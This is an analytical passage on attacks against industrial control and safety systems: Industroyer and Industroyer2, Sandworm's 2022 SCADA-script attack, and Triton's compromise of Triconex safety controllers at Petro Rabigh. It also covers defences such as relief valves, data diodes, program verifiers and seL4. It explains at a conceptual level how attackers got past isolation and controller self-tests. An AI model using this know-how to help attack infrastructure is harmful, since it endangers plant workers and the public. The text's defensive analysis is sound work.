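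The attackers probably hoped to damage equipment, but the evidence does not show that they could have. The months-long outage that Slowik describes would have required several steps that never happened. The Triton attack of the following year also targeted protective equipment, so an interest in such equipment was not unusual.

### People and programs as attackers

The 2015 attack required several people at keyboards and a live connection to each company. The attackers could therefore adapt, and when staff disabled one account, they noticed and used another. Because the attack depended on the live connection, closing the VPN ended it.

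Industroyer needed no connection once installed, and it could send commands faster than an operator could reverse them. But it could not adapt when the relay tool failed, because no attacker was controlling it in real time.

Salazar and colleagues point out that such malware could in principle work behind an air gap, because it needs no human guidance during the attack. Before the 2016 attack, however, the attackers had spent more than two weeks inside the control network, surveying it over a live connection, and the IEC 101 and IEC 104 components needed a list of targets before they could do anything. Two other components could search for targets themselves, although one of these, for IEC 61850, worked reliably only on ABB equipment. An air gap would have forced the attackers to get their information in some other way, as Stuxnet's makers did, and would have made mistakes like those in the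 relay tool harder to discover in advance.

### The attacks of 2022

Defenders found a new version, Industroyer2, on 8 April 2022, early in Russia's full-scale invasion. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) describes its use as an attempt to black out part of Ukraine through a regional energy provider. The new version used only IEC 104, and its list of targets was built into the program. Salazar and colleagues found three network addresses in the list, presumably one per substation, covering 68 breakers in total. The attackers must have known the provider's network in detail before they built the program.

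Industroyer2's developers had also corrected the protocol errors of the 2016 version. The new malware opened each session properly, checked the replies and sent one command every five seconds, whereas the 2016 version had sent two every second. A monitor that looked only for protocol violations would have caught the earlier version but missed this one. Salazar and colleagues suggest checking instead whether it makes sense to operate so many breakers at three substations at once. That requires knowledge of the grid as well as the protocol, and the monitor must also allow for legitimate maintenance.

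The attackers also brought wipers for Windows, Linux and Solaris computers. The attack failed, and *Industroyer2, the ampere strikes back*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gives much of the credit to earlier research on the first Industroyer. Reusing a specialised program saves attackers work but also gives defenders familiar features to look for.

Later that year, attackers caused a power outage without such a program. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), whose company, Mandiant, investigated the incident, describe it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*. Sandworm is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence and researchers link to the earlier grid attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* dates the intrusion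 to June 2022 or earlier and the outage to 10 October, during missile strikes on infrastructure across the country. The attackers ran a wiper two days after the outage.

According to Salazar and colleagues, the attackers used a script to make the victim's own SCADA server carry out a list of instructions in its normal control language, so the orders to the substations came from the legitimate control program. Investigators could not recover the list, so Mandiant says only that these instructions "likely" tripped the breakers. Simultaneous missile strikes make it hard to tell how much the cyberattack added to the damage.

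| Attack | What sent the commands | Other measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, three distribution companies | People using stolen passwords and the companies' control software | Disabled converters, wiped computers, backup power switched off, flooded telephone lines | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| December 2016, transmission substation near Kyiv | Industroyer, at a preset time | A wiper and a failed attempt to disable relays | Outage of just over an hour |
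| April 2022, regional energy provider | Industroyer2, with a built-in list of targets | Wipers for three operating systems | Defenders stopped the attack |
| October 2022, infrastructure operator | The victim's own SCADA server, following a script | A wiper two days later | Power outage during missile strikes |

This method took less effort than writing another tool like Industroyer. Industrial News' *Sandworm unveiled as October 2022 Ukraine infrastructure hackers* quotes Mandiant's estimate that the attackers may have developed the part aimed at the control system in as little as two months. Mandiant thinks the attackers could quickly do the same for other manufacturers' systems.

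Mandiant could not determine how the attackers first got in, but The Record reports that Ukraine's cybersecurity agency blamed inadequate isolation between the office and control networks. The distribution companies had the same weakness in 2015. Better separation might have kept the attackers away from the SCADA server, but once they controlled it, the substations could not distinguish their commands from the operators'.

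## Triton, 2017: the attack on a plant's emergency shutdown system

In the summer of 2017, attackers loaded malware into the safety instrumented system (SIS) of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Security companies call the malware Triton or Trisis, and the US Department of Homeland Security calls it HatMan. Midnight Blue, a security company that analysed the code, describes Triton as the first publicly known malware aimed at industrial safety controllers. The attack caused two emergency shutdowns but no injuries.

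A refinery's SIS protects its workers as well as its equipment. At Petro Rabigh, it covered burner management and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have led to explosions or a release of toxic gas. The Kyiv attackers' relay tool, which had failed a few months earlier, would at worst have wrecked transmission equipment.

The SIS had no air gap. It was on the third step of the isolation scale, with firewalls and remote access between it and the office network. At least one computer on the plant network could load programs into it.

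### Why engineers trusted the SIS

A safety controller is a PLC built to a higher standard than an ordinary one. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that a safety controller's hardware and software must meet IEC 61508, which leads manufacturers to use error-correcting memory, spare components and designs that favour a safe stop over continued operation. If the main processors fail, the controller's output cards can usually move the equipment to a safe state on their own.

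Petro Rabigh used Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each controller has three main processors with separate clocks, power regulation and circuitry. All three run the same program on readings that arrive through separate channels, then vote. If one disagrees with the other two, the majority prevails and the controller corrects the third. According to Dragos, the controller automatically takes a faulty processor out of service.

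Suppose that each processor has a 0.01 chance of being faulty when the plant needs it, and that the faults are independent. Exactly two processors can fail in three different ways, and all three can fail in one. The probability that at least two fail is therefore

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.0003. That is more than thirty times better than a single processor. The vote also keeps one faulty processor from shutting down a healthy plant.

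Accidental faults with a shared cause already weaken this result, as they do for a pair of shutdown valves. If 5 per cent of faults affect all three processors at once, those faults alone contribute 0.0005, more than independent faults do.

Separate circuits do nothing against a bad program, because an engineer loads the same program into all three processors from one workstation. If it is malicious, the processors calculate the same wrong answer and vote for it unanimously. The probability of failure is then 1. Let q be the probability that such a program is in place when the plant needs protection. The controller fails with probability

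q + (1 − q) × 0.0003,

so the attack outweighs all the independent faults once q exceeds 0.0003. That is equivalent to the malicious program being present for a little over two and a half hours a year.

Engineers relied on isolation to keep q close to zero, but Dragos writes that an SIS often has more network connections than its operators know about. Many companies put the safety controllers on the same network as the ordinary controllers to save wiring, and engineers commonly log in to that network from their office computers. A company can instead put the SIS and its workstation behind a firewall that lets readings out and blocks new programs, but then an engineer must walk to the workstation to change anything.

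A Triconex controller has a key switch on the front. The controller accepts changes to its program when the key is in the "program" position and normally refuses them when it is in the "run" position. A remote attacker cannot turn the key, but the switch protects the controller only if someone turns it back to "run" after each change.

### From the office network to the safety controllers

The attackers were in Petro Rabigh's office network by May 2017. E&E News, which investigated the case using interviews and unpublished documents, blames a badly configured firewall for the intrusion. The US Department of the Treasury, in *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War*, says the attackers used phishing. The later US indictment does not explain how the attackers got in, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers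 Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) finds that the refinery had a firewall and a buffer network between its offices and its plant, much as NIST recommends, but had configured the buffer network poorly. The attackers entered through the VPN outside working hours and reached the historian, a server that records plant measurements. From there, they used an administrator's stolen password to log in to an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. They installed a backdoor on that workstation on 29 May.

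The attackers then copied the controllers' log files and studied how the workstation communicated with the controllers. Some controllers had their keys in the "program" position. According to one passage in Idaho National Laboratory's account, the attackers put the key there themselves. Midnight Blue, Dragos and E&E News all describe controllers already in that mode, which is far more plausible because the attackers were working remotely.

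On 2 June the attackers loaded an early version of Triton into one of these controllers. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down.

Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site, then took it to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure. The plant restarted after a week, and the misdiagnosis gave the attackers two more months. Engineers at Maroochy Shire had also at first mistaken an attack for an equipment fault. Such a diagnosis is usually right, because controllers break far more often than anyone attacks them.

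The attackers used the time to test their programs repeatedly and steal more passwords. Alarms in the control room showed that safety controllers were in program mode, but operators dismissed them because their procedures required them only to acknowledge such alarms once a day. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommended an alarm for this condition. Petro Rabigh already had one, so the advice helps only if someone is required to respond to the alarm by finding out why the key is in that position and turning it back.

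Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 traces that the attackers' preparations could have left, and thinks staff were fairly likely to notice 14 of them. Its analysts knew what to look for, as they did when they made a similar count for the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

On 4 August the attackers loaded a new version of the malware into one controller, and within hours it had copied itself to others. A processor in the burner management system then raised an alarm about its redundancy, and the safety controllers began an emergency shutdown. E&E News gives the time of the shutdown as 7:43 p.m. Idaho National Laboratory gives 7:43 p.m. as the time of the installation in one place and of the shutdown in another, although its own account puts several hours between them. The malware infected at least six controllers.

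The engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time they searched more widely and found unexplained traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which owned 37.5 per cent of Petro Rabigh, sent a team that found the Triton files and a lot of other malware. Nobody could at first rule out an insider. The team also worried that the attackers had left programs that would act as soon as the connection was lost.

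Removing the attackers was harder than in Ukraine in 2015, where closing the VPN had ended the attack. In mid-August the attackers realised that the investigators had found them, and they deleted Triton from the workstations. When the company changed its passwords and began to send staff login codes by text message, the attackers changed phone numbers in its contact lists to capture the codes. Some weeks after the shutdown, they broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had responded.

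The plant was back in operation on 14 August. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks much too low. E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so a ten-day stop could have cost that little only if it affected a tiny part of the complex.

### What the malware could do

Triton ran on the engineering workstation, disguised as Schneider's program for reading the controllers' logs. It used the real engineering software's protocol, which did not require the sender to prove its identity. A controller in program mode therefore accepted code from Triton, just as the PLCs at Natanz had accepted code from an infected laptop. Schneider had never published the protocol, so the attackers must have worked it out from the software and its network traffic.

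The malware then placed a hidden component in the controller's memory, where it waited for instructions. The attackers could use this component to read or change the memory and run any code. Setting the key to "run" beforehand could have stopped the first infection, but turning it to "run" later would not have removed the component or stopped it from working. Restarting the controller would probably have removed it, since it existed only in working memory, although Midnight Blue was less sure of this than Idaho National Laboratory.

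Dragos wrote in December 2017 that Triton did not exploit a flaw, but Schneider's investigators later found that it had exploited a previously unknown one in the controller's built-in software. Both findings can be right if they refer to different steps: the attackers could load a program without any flaw, but needed one to take full control of the memory. Schneider fixed the flaw in a version released in June 2018. The FBI warned four years later that plants were still using older versions.

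None of this would have caused an accident by itself. The hidden component let the attackers deliver another program, which might have made the SIS ignore high pressure, raised the limit at which it acts, or shut the plant down on command. Investigators found no such program. Midnight Blue suggests that the attackers may have planned to add it after infecting enough controllers, or may not have written it yet.

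The voting design explains why the plant stopped on 4 August. Besides comparing their outputs, the three processors compare their data and programs at regular intervals. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that FireEye, the US security company whose subsidiary Mandiant investigated the incident, found that this comparison had failed. A controller whose processors' programs do not match may not act correctly in an emergency, so Schneider's engineers had designed it to go to its safe state immediately.

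The comparison between processors was designed to catch accidents, such as a memory error that corrupts one processor's copy of the program. It checks the copies against one another but has no independent record of what the plant's engineers wanted the program to do. It would therefore have passed a malicious program that was identical in all three processors and did not otherwise disturb them. The false meter readings described earlier evade a grid's residual check similarly, because they agree with each other.

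The attackers knew about some of the controller's self-tests. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Triton disabled a test that compares the software in memory with the stored original. The malware could also try to return the controller to its previous state if something went wrong, and overwrite its own code with a harmless program if that failed. The FBI attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which these precautions evidently did not cover.

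### The layer calculation when an attacker controls both systems

The pressure-vessel example is based on layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which engineers in the process industries use to decide how reliable an SIS needs to be. LOPA assumes that the layers of protection are independent. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that this assumption no longer holds between the control system and the SIS once an analyst counts cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure.

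At Petro Rabigh the attackers had access to both. For a plant in that position, the accident rate becomes the rate of successful attacks.

If one attack succeeded every 1,000 years, the expected number of accidents would be 0.001 a year, 100 times the calculated risk. An attacker who controls only one of the two systems adds far less risk. The table applies this invented rate to each case and assumes that an attacker who reaches only the SIS disables it for a year and waits for an accidental upset.

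| What the attacker controls | Rate of upsets | Chance that the alarm and operator fail | Chance that the SIS fails | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system (the original calculation) | 0.1 a year | 0.1 | 0.001 | One in 100,000 years |
| The control system only | 0.001 a year | 1 | 0.001 | One in 1,000,000 years |
| The SIS only | 0.1 a year | 0.1 | 0.001 (disabled for one year in 1,000) | One in 100,000 years |
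| Both systems | 0.001 a year | 1 | 1 | One in 1,000 years |

The risks in the last three rows add to the accidental risk in the first. An attack on the control system alone raises the total by a tenth, and an attack on the SIS alone doubles it. Control of both systems raises the total to 101 times the accidental risk. Keeping the SIS out of reach of someone who has already captured the control system therefore reduces the added risk by a factor of 1,000 in this example, but a shared workstation or password eliminates that reduction.

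Better safety hardware hardly reduces the total risk. If the owner makes the SIS ten times more reliable, the accidental risk falls from 0.00001 to 0.000001 a year, but the total falls by less than 1 per cent, from 0.00101 to 0.001001. Halving the number of successful attacks would cut the total almost in half.

These results depend on the rate of successful attacks, which nobody knows. Only one intrusion of this kind is publicly known, and it did not cause an accident. The rate also depends on whether a government wants to damage this plant this year. To justify the original figure of one accident in 100,000 years, an owner would have to show that successful attacks are even rarer than that, and no amount of operating experience could show it.

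Dragos and Midnight Blue both stress, though, that compromising the security of an SIS controller does not automatically make the plant unsafe. The attacker must know which limit to remove and how to push the process past it, and both differ even between plants that make the same product. Mechanical safeguards that no program can alter may still prevent the damage. These difficulties reduce the number of successful attacks in the calculation and are a good reason to think that number is small, but they do not restore the missing factor of 1,000.

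### Did the safety system work?

Automation World writes that the SIS responded appropriately by shutting the plant down. In August 2025, Dragos credited the shutdown to a minor coding error by the attackers. Both accounts are accurate, because the error produced a mismatch and the controllers reacted to it as designed.

The controllers detected an inconsistency rather than recognising a malicious program, so a better-written program that avoided the inconsistency could escape detection. The first version of Triton lasted minutes before it tripped the plant, while the second lasted hours and spread to other controllers. Two attempts are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the attackers were learning.

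The controllers' design probably helped expose the attack, along with luck. The attackers had months of access and enough skill to reconstruct an unpublished protocol, yet they triggered a shutdown both times. Schneider's engineers had built the controllers to compare three processors in order to catch hardware faults. This made it hard to write code that could change a running program in all three without disturbing the comparisons. The controllers also shut the plant down by default when they detected a fault. If they had stayed in their last state, as many industrial devices do, the refinery would have kept running with Triton installed.

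The shutdown of 4 August exposed the intrusion, but it did not prevent an imminent explosion. E&E News opens its account by describing safety systems acting in a last-gasp effort to stop a gas release. However, the same article says that the engineers found nothing out of the ordinary in the plant, and nobody recovered a program that would have caused a release. The company could have discovered the intrusion after the June shutdown, but the specialists treated the fault as a hardware problem.

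A controller that stops the plant whenever it detects a possible problem also gives an attacker an easy way to halt production. Dragos considers this the most likely use of an attack on an SIS, because it takes much less knowledge than causing an explosion. Even an unexplained configuration change could keep a plant idle while engineers work out whether they can still trust their safety equipment. Refinery operators can accept this tradeoff because a refinery is safe when stopped, and they lose only money.

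### What the attackers wanted

The attackers caused a shutdown on 2 June but stayed for two more months, improved the malware and tried again, which suggests that they wanted neither that shutdown nor the later one. FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. As further evidence, Midnight Blue notes that the attackers had compromised the control system as well as the SIS, and that they tried several times to load specific logic into the controllers when they could simply have switched them off.

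The US indictment alleges that the attackers' goal was extensive damage. According to Dark Reading's summary of the indictment, they had learned enough to disable the safety shutdown in a way that could cause a catastrophic failure. SecurityWeek quotes Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, calling Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people". Dragos had been more cautious in 2017, when it wrote that nobody knew exactly what the malware's safety implications would be.

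Lee's description goes further than the evidence supports. The attackers clearly wanted to be able to disable protection that people's lives depended on, and they accepted the danger of experimenting with it in a working refinery. But the evidence doesn't show that anyone had decided to use that ability. E&E News's sources thought the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment, and it reported that their ultimate goal remains unknown. The missing final program is equally consistent with an unfinished attack and with an ability held in reserve for a future conflict.

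The choice of victim does not make the attackers' purpose clear either. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and King Salman visited Moscow two months after the shutdown. Some observers have therefore suggested that Petro Rabigh was a convenient place to practise for other targets.

### The case against a Moscow institute

Iran was the first suspect. It had a motive, and investigators found signs that a group linked to its government had also probed Petro Rabigh's networks. But in October 2018 FireEye published evidence pointing to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state institute in Moscow. Someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton, and FireEye linked much of the attackers' activity to that address and to a particular person at the institute.

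FireEye was highly confident that the institute was involved in the intrusion, but wrote that it had no specific evidence about who developed Triton itself. It inferred that the institute had the expertise to develop it. FireEye could not rule out that employees had acted without the institute's approval, though it found this less plausible.

The US government has since made stronger claims. The Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020 and has stated without qualification that the institute built the malware. A grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and prosecutors made the indictment public in March 2022. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists charges of conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer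 fraud. The first two carry up to 20 years in prison each, and the third up to five.

According to the same announcement, an indictment is only an allegation and the law presumes Gladkikh innocent. Days later the Treasury sanctioned him, along with the institute's general director, Sergei Bobkov, and a deputy, Konstantin Malevanyy. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about people who attack US infrastructure for a foreign government.

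FireEye's evidence is consistent with the American charges, so the institute was very likely involved. It is harder for outsiders to judge who wrote the code, because the Treasury did not publish the evidence behind its statement. It is even less certain how far up the Russian government the decision went.

### The group after 2017

FireEye calls the attackers TEMP.Veles, and Dragos calls them Xenotime. According to the Department of Justice, they researched refineries owned by an American company from February to July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into its computers. The group had written Triton for one controller model, but SecurityWeek reports that it was also active against plants in other regions with different safety systems.

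The group also targeted the companies that supply industrial equipment. MITRE's *TEMP.Veles* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, last revised in July 2026, records this and a second campaign. In that campaign the group again relied on stolen VPN accounts, common administrative tools and files renamed to look legitimate. A supplier can be a route into many plants at once, as the contractors around Natanz were for Stuxnet.

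In March 2022 the FBI warned that the institute was still targeting energy companies worldwide. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), published the same day with the FBI and the Department of Energy, reported no sign that these attackers had intentionally disrupted any American energy infrastructure. Dragos wrote in 2025 that it had identified the group in several facilities in the Middle East.

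None of these organisations describes a second plant in which the group loaded Triton into a safety controller. Its exposure in 2017 may have made the tool less useful, or later intrusions may remain secret or undiscovered. Much of the work would have to be redone for a new target, because Triton worked only on one processor model running a narrow range of software versions. Anyone adapting it must also learn how the new target's process can fail. Other attackers can now study Triton, because copies became publicly available within weeks of its disclosure in December 2017. The FBI expects that someone could use the same approach against other manufacturers' safety systems.

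## Defences that do not depend on isolation

Stuxnet, the Ukrainian grid attacks and Triton all reached controllers that the owners had meant to keep out of an attacker's reach. Engineers can also limit the harm once an intruder is on the network, using defences that range from a spring-loaded valve to an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Each defence makes an assumption in the safety calculation true again, but usually costs money or reduces flexibility.

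### Physical limits that no program can override

Suppose a PLC operates the valve that feeds gas into a pressure vessel. The system also has two devices without cables. One is a fixed orifice in the feed line, a steel plate with a hole that admits at most 10 kilograms of gas per second. The other is a relief valve on top of the vessel. A spring holds it shut until the gas reaches a set pressure, at which point the valve passes 12 kilograms per second.

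The worst thing a controller program can do is open the feed fully and shut every other outlet. If m is the mass of gas in the vessel, then at the set pressure

dm/dt ≤ 10 − 12 = −2 kg/s.

The vessel is losing gas, so the pressure falls. A program can push the pressure up to the set point as often as it likes, but never past it. Nothing in the argument refers to the program, so it makes no difference whether an engineer, an attacker or an AI system wrote it. (Real relief valves need a little extra pressure to open fully, so designers leave a margin between the set point and the strength of the vessel.)

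Without the relief valve, there would be little time to react. If the vessel holds 50 cubic metres of nitrogen at room temperature, an inflow of 10 kilograms per second raises the pressure by about 0.17 bar every second, or 10 bar in just under a minute.

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and an attacker may be able to change some of them. The orifice has a maximum flow because gas cannot pass through it faster than the local speed of sound, but that maximum rises in proportion to the upstream pressure. If an attacker can speed up a compressor and raise the supply pressure by more than 20 per cent, over 12 kilograms of gas per second will enter. The supply pressure therefore needs its own limit, as does any heater, because heating a closed vessel raises the pressure even when no gas enters. The fluid must also be the one the engineers assumed, since liquid or foam flows through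 both devices quite differently from gas.

The valve must also work. Suppose that it is stuck 1 time in 100. In the Triton example, an attacker who controlled both the control system and the SIS caused an accident once in 1,000 years, at an invented rate of successful attacks. The relief valve reduces this to once in 100,000 years, and it would divide the accident rate by 100 whatever the true rate of successful attacks. Multiplying the probabilities is valid again here because an attacker with only network access can't jam the valve, and can't time the attack for a day when it is stuck unless he can read maintenance records that show this.

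A spring-loaded relief valve has no settings that anyone can change over a network. The exhaust valves at Natanz had the same purpose, but they depended on programmable controllers.

For many hazards, no fixed device can set a safe limit. Grid operators must be able to open breakers, so no such device can rule out the breaker positions that black out a city. The damage in an Aurora attack depends on when a breaker closes, so a device that limits physical quantities does not help. A runaway chemical reaction makes gas and heat inside the vessel, perhaps faster than any feed line could supply them. If the gas is toxic, the relief valve protects the vessel by venting it, and safety then depends on the flare or scrubber downstream. fast16 did its damage with wrong numbers, which a physical safety device cannot prevent.

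Physical limits also constrain the owner. Even when the market is good, the plant in the example cannot take in 11 kilograms per second until someone stops it and drills a larger hole.

### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory has turned this way of thinking into a method for whole organisations, *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*, which starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network he targets. Cyber-informed engineering is the broader practice behind it. Engineers already ask at the design stage what happens if a pump fails, and they should also ask what happens if someone misuses it. A waterworks, for example, can buy a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose.

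Idaho National Laboratory describes four steps. The owner first identifies the few events with the gravest effects, then the devices and components that make those events possible. The owner next works out specific, plausible routes an attacker could use to manipulate these devices, and finally develops mitigations, protections and tripwires. For the pressure vessel, the event would be a rupture, the devices would include the feed valve's PLC and the SIS, and the route might be a contractor's laptop. The final step would produce the orifice and the relief valve, and perhaps an alarm that sounds when somebody leaves a safety controller in program mode.

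The method helps the owner decide which premises to spend money securing, but does not itself secure any of them. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, describes its goal as finding the most essential processes. It is also labour-intensive. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021), the laboratory conducts its top-level studies with companies whose services are critical to national security, in cooperation with three US government departments. An ordinary chemical plant would have to do most of the work itself.

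Peterson (2021), a control-security consultant, liked much of the method but was disappointed that it does not focus mainly on reducing consequences. The laboratory's staff had argued for over two years that a well-resourced attacker will gain full control of the system whatever the owner does. If that is right, nearly all the effort should go into limiting what an attacker can do with full control. The laboratory replies in effect that it delivers engineering changes and "not just cyber controls". Peterson still has a point, because studying attack routes and laying tripwires help to catch an intruder but don't limit what an undetected one can do. An owner who accepts the staff's assumption should judge the result by how many of the gravest events have become physically impossible.

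### One-way links and the need for a way in

A data diode is a stricter form of isolation, included here because it does not depend on correct configuration. Its hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the office end. According to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from six other countries, the advantage over a firewall is that nobody can restore two-way traffic by mistake.

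Most network software relies on replies to what it sends, so a diode needs helper programs on both sides. Plants often use a diode to copy the historian. A program inside the plant reads new values from the historian and sends them across the diode, and another program outside writes them into a replica that office staff consult. An attacker who takes over the replica can mislead the office but has no path back to the process.

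An outward-only link in front of the historian would have closed the route the Triton attackers took to the engineering workstation. A diode between the offices and the control networks would have kept the attackers who struck Ukraine in 2015 from logging in, but it would also have locked out staff who worked remotely. OT Security Notes (2026) lists remote access among the things a diode cannot provide. A diode would also not work between a control room and its substations, because readings must travel one way and commands the other.

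For owners who cannot give up remote support, the NCSC recommends a temporary connection through a gateway in a buffer network. The supplier connects to the gateway, and the plant opens the connection from its own side only for as long as the work takes. An attacker who steals the supplier's password can then reach the plant only while that connection is open. This is much better than a permanent VPN, but the plant still has a firewalled network with remote access.

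Even a plant that only publishes its readings has to let in new programs for its controllers and patches for its computers. Some designers add a second diode that points inward, with software on the plant side to interpret incoming data. NCSC regards this pair as a bad pattern because the inward diode would deliver a malicious file, which could take over that software by exploiting a flaw in it. At the least, NCSC wants hardware to check the structure of incoming data before any software on the trusted side reads it. An inward diode is more useful for sending logs into an isolated network where analysts look for intruders.

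More often, a person carries the files in. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, describes how staff at American plants authorise each portable device for a specific task, limit its movement from less secure to more secure equipment, and scan it for viruses. NEI concludes that the plants are well protected against attacks like Stuxnet. Scanning contributes little to that protection, given that no antivirus company recognised Stuxnet's valve attack for five years. Restricting movement is the better precaution, because Stuxnet spread from one customer to the next on contractors' laptops and USB sticks.

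Staff have to apply these rules every time, though. Power Magazine reports that controls on removable media worked at Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company, but each connection needed careful validation, and the workload grew with the amount of digital equipment. Urenco worried that it could not keep the checks consistent across its sites. A diode keeps data flowing one way without anyone's attention, but removable media can bypass it, so a tired technician who misses a check can let malware through.

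### Checking a program before the controller runs it

Stuxnet and Triton both depended on controllers that accepted whatever program the engineering software sent them. In 2014 McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and the University of Miami described a defence against this in *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code*. A small computer on the cable between the plant network and a PLC intercepts each new program and passes it on only if the program satisfies safety rules written by the plant's engineers. Controller makers offered little protection of their own. Four companies with 74 per cent of the market relied on passwords that users could switch off.

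The rules describe what the controller may do over time. At a crossroads, for example, the two green lights must never be on together. The verifier must prove that no sequence of inputs can make the program break a rule. Trying the inputs one by one would take far too long, because a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values.

The verifier therefore treats an input as an unknown, as in algebra, and follows each path through the program. In the paper's small example, the program halves any input above 10, leaves other inputs unchanged, then adds 6 and sends out the result, which must never exceed 12. Without halving, the output is the input plus 6, which is too high for inputs above 6 and up to 10. With halving, the output is half the input plus 6, which is too high for inputs above 12. All possible inputs therefore fall into four ranges, and the verifier can report either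 of the two that break the rule as a counterexample.

A PLC runs its program many times a second and remembers some values from one run to the next. The verifier builds a graph in which each step is one run, merges equivalent states, and searches for any path that breaks a rule. If every further step leads back to a state already in the graph, the result holds for any number of runs. Otherwise the search stops at a fixed depth.

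McLaughlin and colleagues tested six programs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer with a 700-megahertz processor. The programs controlled traffic lights, an assembly line, a machine that stacks and melts items, a parcel sorter, a railway interlocking and a process variable such as temperature. In one trial, the researchers altered a few lines of the traffic-light program so that both directions turned green after one normal cycle. The verifier rejected the program, gave the timer values that triggered the fault, and allowed the researchers to trace it to the exact instruction responsible.

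For the traffic lights, building the graph to a depth of 10 took about a minute on the Raspberry Pi and less than 10 seconds on a desktop computer. At a depth of 14, these times rose to 17 minutes and 2 minutes. The whole check took less than three minutes on average at a depth of 10. That is a short delay for a check that runs only when an engineer changes a program, but the increase between depths 10 and 14 suggests that larger programs could take much longer. The number of states was still a main obstacle for researchers in this field in 2026.

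An attacker could exploit the verifier's limited depth by writing a program that counts to 15 before it does any harm. Waiting on a timer would not work, because the verifier allows for a timer to expire at any moment. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest refusing any program that produces more than 14 different outputs in a row without repeating, and raising that limit where a plant needs longer sequences. They note that Stuxnet's speed attack used only three different outputs.

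A rule limiting motor speed would probably have stopped the motor-speed attack at Natanz, because no engineer there had a reason to command 1,410 hertz. The valve attack would have been harder to stop, because closing an isolation valve was a normal action there. The engineers would have needed to think in advance of a rule limiting how many valves in a stage could close at once. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 did not load a controller program.

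The verifier also has limits, which its designers acknowledge. It cannot detect forged sensor readings. "Never both green" holds whatever the sensors report, but a rule to close the feed when the pressure is high fails if the reported pressure is false. The verifier also offers no protection once an attacker has corrupted the controller's built-in software, as Triton's makers did, because such a controller can ignore the approved program. Because a plant may need to change a controller urgently, the design allows a physical switch that bypasses the check, which an insider on the plant floor could also use.

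### Software with a proof: seL4 and HACMS

Any program that checks other programs needs a trustworthy computer to run on. An ordinary operating system has millions of lines of code, and one flaw in its core can give an attacker access to everything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core reduced to the few functions that need full privileges. It has about 10,000 lines of C, and its developers have proved that the code behaves exactly as a mathematical specification requires.

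They also proved that the kernel keeps programs apart. Each program holds a set of capabilities, tokens that identify an object and what the holder may do with it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that if program A's only right over program B is to send it messages, A can change only itself, B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or running. A can never acquire more rights than the designer's policy gives it. The proof holds whatever code A runs, even if an attacker has rewritten it, so nobody has to predict the attack.

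The US defence research agency DARPA tested this idea on vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a "red team" of professional intruders received the source code and all the design documents, and had six weeks to break in remotely. In the first round they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

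The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in a restricted language that rules out the memory errors many attacks depend on. They also proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The new version had about 80,000 lines of code in the restricted language and kept nearly all the old functions. The red team spent another six weeks attacking it and did not break in.

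In the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for Linux and an unverified camera program. They gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if a break-in had already succeeded. The red team destroyed the camera program during a flight but could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight.

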